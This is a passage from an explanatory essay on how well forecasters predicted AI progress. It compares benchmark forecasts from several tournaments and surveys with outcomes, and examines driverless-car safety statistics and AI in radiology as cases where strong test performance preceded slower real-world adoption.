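A year later the forecasts were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles, respectively, of the forecast distributions he had published in July 2022. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements, such as more training on mathematics and better prompts, and could easily imagine a gain of about 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points,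 and he had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data.

Hypermind's forecasters did worst of the groups that Steinhardt compared. In July 2022, their median forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt calculated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%, so researchers could probably have beaten the forecast with existing methods. The actual result was far outside the forecasters' distribution. They did much better on MATH, where their range was fairly narrow and contained the result.

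### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They answered questions on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to events that later happened.

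| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. These figures greatly overstate how badly both groups did because, as in Steinhardt's contest, anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on every question. Still, both groups underestimated progress all four times, the superforecasters by more. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva.

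The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The superforecasters' habit of assuming slow change may have made their AI forecasts worse, though it works well in most fields. The tournament's results support this assumption. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

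This is the broadest direct comparison between human forecasts and extrapolation, but it provides little evidence about AI tests. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that hardly changed, and both rules do well on such questions. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

### Panels since 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). One question was about the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About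 the Future of AI Research*. The problems change from quarter to quarter, so later scores could be lower, but the institute counts the best result, so the answer can no longer fall below 33%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's overall impact.

Another group did much better over the same period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on the best scores they expected by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

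| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by an average of 30, even if it had started from the o3 results.

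The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations given by a few dozen respondents and found that many had judged by how hard the test looked, or assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, instead of extending the existing trend. Simple extrapolation would probably have been more accurate, as it would have been for the 1997 forecast that Go would take a century.

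Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason, but OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more likely, because the flawed problems seemed to limit scores to at most 83.6%, below the median forecast. Respondents had reasoned sensibly that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve, but they overestimated the score at which the curve would level off.

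These respondents were unusual in that most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That may have kept them from underestimating progress, as forecasters usually do. But within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. A simpler explanation is that they were forecasting only one year ahead, in most cases with recent scores to work from. Even so, people who expect fast progress can underestimate it within a year. In mid-January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) forecast how long the software tasks that AI systems can complete would become during the year, and by early March the figure already looked clearly too low.

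### How wording and selection bias the record

Two questions with the same meaning can get different answers. In 2016, researchers were asked when there would be an even chance of a computer-written top-40 hit, and the median answer was in 10 years. When the question instead asked for the probability of such a hit within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. If no such hit appears in that time, the first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.08. If one does, the first still gets 0.25, but the second gets 0.53. In a sample of ten tasks, Rethink Priorities found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three. The score of 0.21 therefore depends on how the questions were asked as well as on the researchers' judgement.

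Some forecasting questions omit a rule that later decides the answer, such as whether a model may run programs. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, about 15 points above the record from June. Readers of Steinhardt's second review disagreed about whether this counted. Some objected that the contests that supplied many of the problems forbid calculators, and that a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand numbers. Others thought that people would want to know what a system can do with its tools.

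Organisers of recent contests mostly pick tests on which systems still do badly and which developers are eager to improve. Scores on such tests probably rise faster than on an average task, so judging forecasters by these tests will make them look too pessimistic. The 2016 list also included laundry and Angry Birds, which attracted less effort, and the forecasts for those tasks were too early.

Outsiders also lack information that developers have. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before it was public. The other participants were partly guessing when OpenAI would announce a result it already had.

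## Driverless cars and radiology: from test performance to use

Forecasting contests mostly cover test scores, but people who plan around AI usually want to know when a system will do a job in practice. Driverless cars and programs that read medical scans are the two best-known cases where confident forecasts of this kind went wrong. Early systems of both kinds did well on tests, but practical use came later than forecast or in a different form.

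### Promises about driverless cars

In 2007 six cars drove themselves through a mock town in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA. Around 2015, companies began giving dates for when their cars would do the same on public roads.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | a drive across the United States without human control by the end of 2017 | no such drive by that date |
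| Ford, 2016 | taxis without steering wheels in service in 2021 | its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022, lost its California permits in 2023 and lost its funding in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | up to 20,000 Jaguar cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | about 70,000 trips a day in 2026 |
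| Tesla, 2019 | a million robotaxis in 2020 | no driverless miles in its published count until January 2026 |

These promises are famous partly because they failed, and the companies had investors to impress, so they are weak evidence of what engineers expected.

The service that arrived also differs from what many people had imagined, which was a car its owner could send anywhere. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs taxis in selected areas, and remote staff advise a car when it meets something confusing. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, notes that no existing vehicle can drive itself in all conditions.

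Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It operated in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By December it had 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos*). Most of those rides are in California, where the state regulator's data show about 357,000 a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

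Even after Waymo's service was running, extrapolation predicted its growth poorly. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. At the end of 2025, the figure was still around half that. Ridership depends on cars, permits and customers as well as on how well the software drives, so the slowdown doesn't mean the driving stopped improving.

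Companies can also scale back after expanding. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that Waymo took its cars off all US freeways in November 2026 after a number of traffic incidents, although it continues testing there with trained staff.

### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes, and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

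The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. A count of 3 could occur by chance if the expected number were as low as 1 or as high as 8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The first figure depends on Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes, which assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, which is still large.

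The IIHS study is a useful check because Waymo did not carry it out. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied greatly by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, and the IIHS study does not cover them in enough detail to show how safe Waymo's cars are there.

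Waymo's safety relative to human drivers has been much steadier than its expansion. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, found 85% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023. That estimate was based on only about three crashes, but it was close to the 82% reduction measured over 38 times the distance. Early results on the road therefore predicted later ones fairly well, at least while Waymo chose where its cars would drive.

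Other companies have far less evidence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, Tesla claims no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles between January and October 2026, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. But a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in eight, so Tesla's record can't show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's. The comparison with human drivers also depends on using similar roads, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays an analysis of federal crash reports, describes the rides as mainly slow trips in limited areas.

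### How many miles would prove safety?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so showing that a car causes fewer of them takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how much longer. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has that death rate *F* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

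*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover enough miles to demonstrate their safety. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

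Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate it would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

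The distance needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were a 20% improvement over human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far at its present pace. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below the human rate, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower, and Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. These figures use the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, so a fair test would need a local benchmark.

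### Why good average driving predicted so little

Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the difficulty of driving becomes visible only gradually, because a car has to be able to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to encounter rarer problems. These include fire hoses across the road, police directing traffic, people who put traffic cones on the car's bonnet to confuse it, and wet concrete, which one of Cruise's cars drove into.

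A simple model shows how slowly testing removes such failures. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, a fleet meets each kind about once in 10 million miles, and the software fails the first time it meets each kind but never again.

| Test miles | Kinds not yet met | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 905 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 |
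| 30 million | 50 | 200,000 |
| 50 million | 7 | 1.5 million |

After a million miles, the cars in this model drive more than 99.99% of miles without a failure, yet they have hardly improved since the start. People have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to Waymo's figures, and the cars would need over 30 million miles before their failures became rarer than that. Most failures would not injure anyone, so this comparison makes the cars look more dangerous than they are. Real situations are not equally rare, though, and the rarest would take much longer to find. Good results in ordinary conditions are weak evidence of good results in unusual ones, as with the superhuman Go programs that amateurs learned to beat.

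### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo tried instead to predict progress in driving from compute. They trained 84 neural networks on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network received five seconds of movement by cars, cyclists and pedestrians, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted the next eleven seconds.

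The loss fell along a power law plus a constant as compute grew more than 100-fold. Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant more likely reflects the limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified description of each scene than irreducible uncertainty about what other road users will do. As in the translation experiments at Baidu, the constant is not necessarily the lowest loss possible on the task.

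They also adapted the networks to steer a car along a route supplied in advance, and tested them in 30-second simulations. Larger networks failed less often, which is encouraging because earlier studies had found that better predictions did not always produce better driving. But the researchers say they tested too small a range of compute to establish a power law for any of the driving measures.

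A forecaster could use this study to predict that more compute will improve motion forecasting, but not to predict a crash rate. A simulated run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, for example by waiting too long at a junction. The networks were given a ready-made description of the scene, so the study left out crashes caused by mistakes in seeing the road. Driving straight ahead dominates the training data, so the average loss depends mostly on the situations that matter least for safety.

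### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet competition four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 35% over the same decade, so the real increase was nearer 10%, but one would expect pay to fall in a disappearing profession.

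AI has not replaced radiologists, even though many products are available. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible brain haemorrhage so that a radiologist looks at the scan sooner, or measuring a nodule in the lung.

Good test results had misled hospitals before, when American clinics widely adopted an older generation of programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared over 600,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with or without these programs. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the programs and 87.3% without them.

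Newer programs have done much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which a program first scored each mammogram for risk and only those with the highest risk went to two radiologists.

| Result | Two readers | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
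| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The program cut reading work by 44% while radiologists found more cancers. The last row matters because finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the new procedure was not much worse. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports using the program to replace many second readings but doesn't test whether it could work alone.

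### Three causes of the gap

Programs often do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.82 at a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of images from one training institution and about 1% from the other, and a network could identify an image's institution almost perfectly. Ranking patients by institution alone would have scored 0.86, so much of the 0.93 reflected where the images came from rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

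Better training data can fix that problem, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study, radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals spent about 36% of their time reading images and the rest on other work, such as performing procedures, supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If a program did all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64), so demand for scans would have to rise by about 56% to keep the same number employed. That is a large increase, but cheaper and faster reading could encourage doctors to order more scans.

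Rules and liability would limit use even if a program read every image perfectly. US regulations require a qualified doctor to interpret each mammogram, and a hospital that relied on a program alone would have to settle who is liable for a missed cancer. In the European Union, however, a program called ChestLink received certification in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

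Each cause's contribution is hard to measure because the causes reinforce one another. Regulators are cautious partly because programs have failed in new hospitals. The causes are also hard to separate for driverless cars. Tesla still has safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area because of state rules, but Waymo has permission to run without them there, so the rules alone don't explain the difference between the two services.

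### Were the forecasts only early?

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had been talking only about image analysis. The MASAI trial partly supports this view, and driverless taxis support it more strongly. People who said in 2020 that such cars would never work in a busy city were wrong. If Waymo's rides keep doubling every 20 months, roughly the pace since April 2025, the company will reach its million trips a day around 2033, about eleven years late.

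But a delay of that size matters to anyone who used the forecast. A student who avoided radiology in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay, and even the ten years in Hinton's more cautious estimate ended in 2026. His later explanation also changes the claim. Advice to stop training radiologists follows only if image analysis is most of their work, or if demand for scans stays about the same.

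The best evidence on radiology would come from hospitals where programs are allowed to report scans without a radiologist. If those hospitals soon need fewer radiologists for the same number of patients, without missing more disease, then Hinton was mainly early. If the programs read scans well but the hospitals keep hiring, he was right about the task but wrong about demand for radiologists. For driverless cars, the best evidence would be how much work it takes to start service in each new city. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and its present crash comparison includes no city with appreciable snow. If forecasters were wrong only about timing, Waymo should open in new cities faster as it gains experience, need less help from remote staff and return to freeways. If its cars keep failing in new ways in each new city, the forecasters also misjudged the task.
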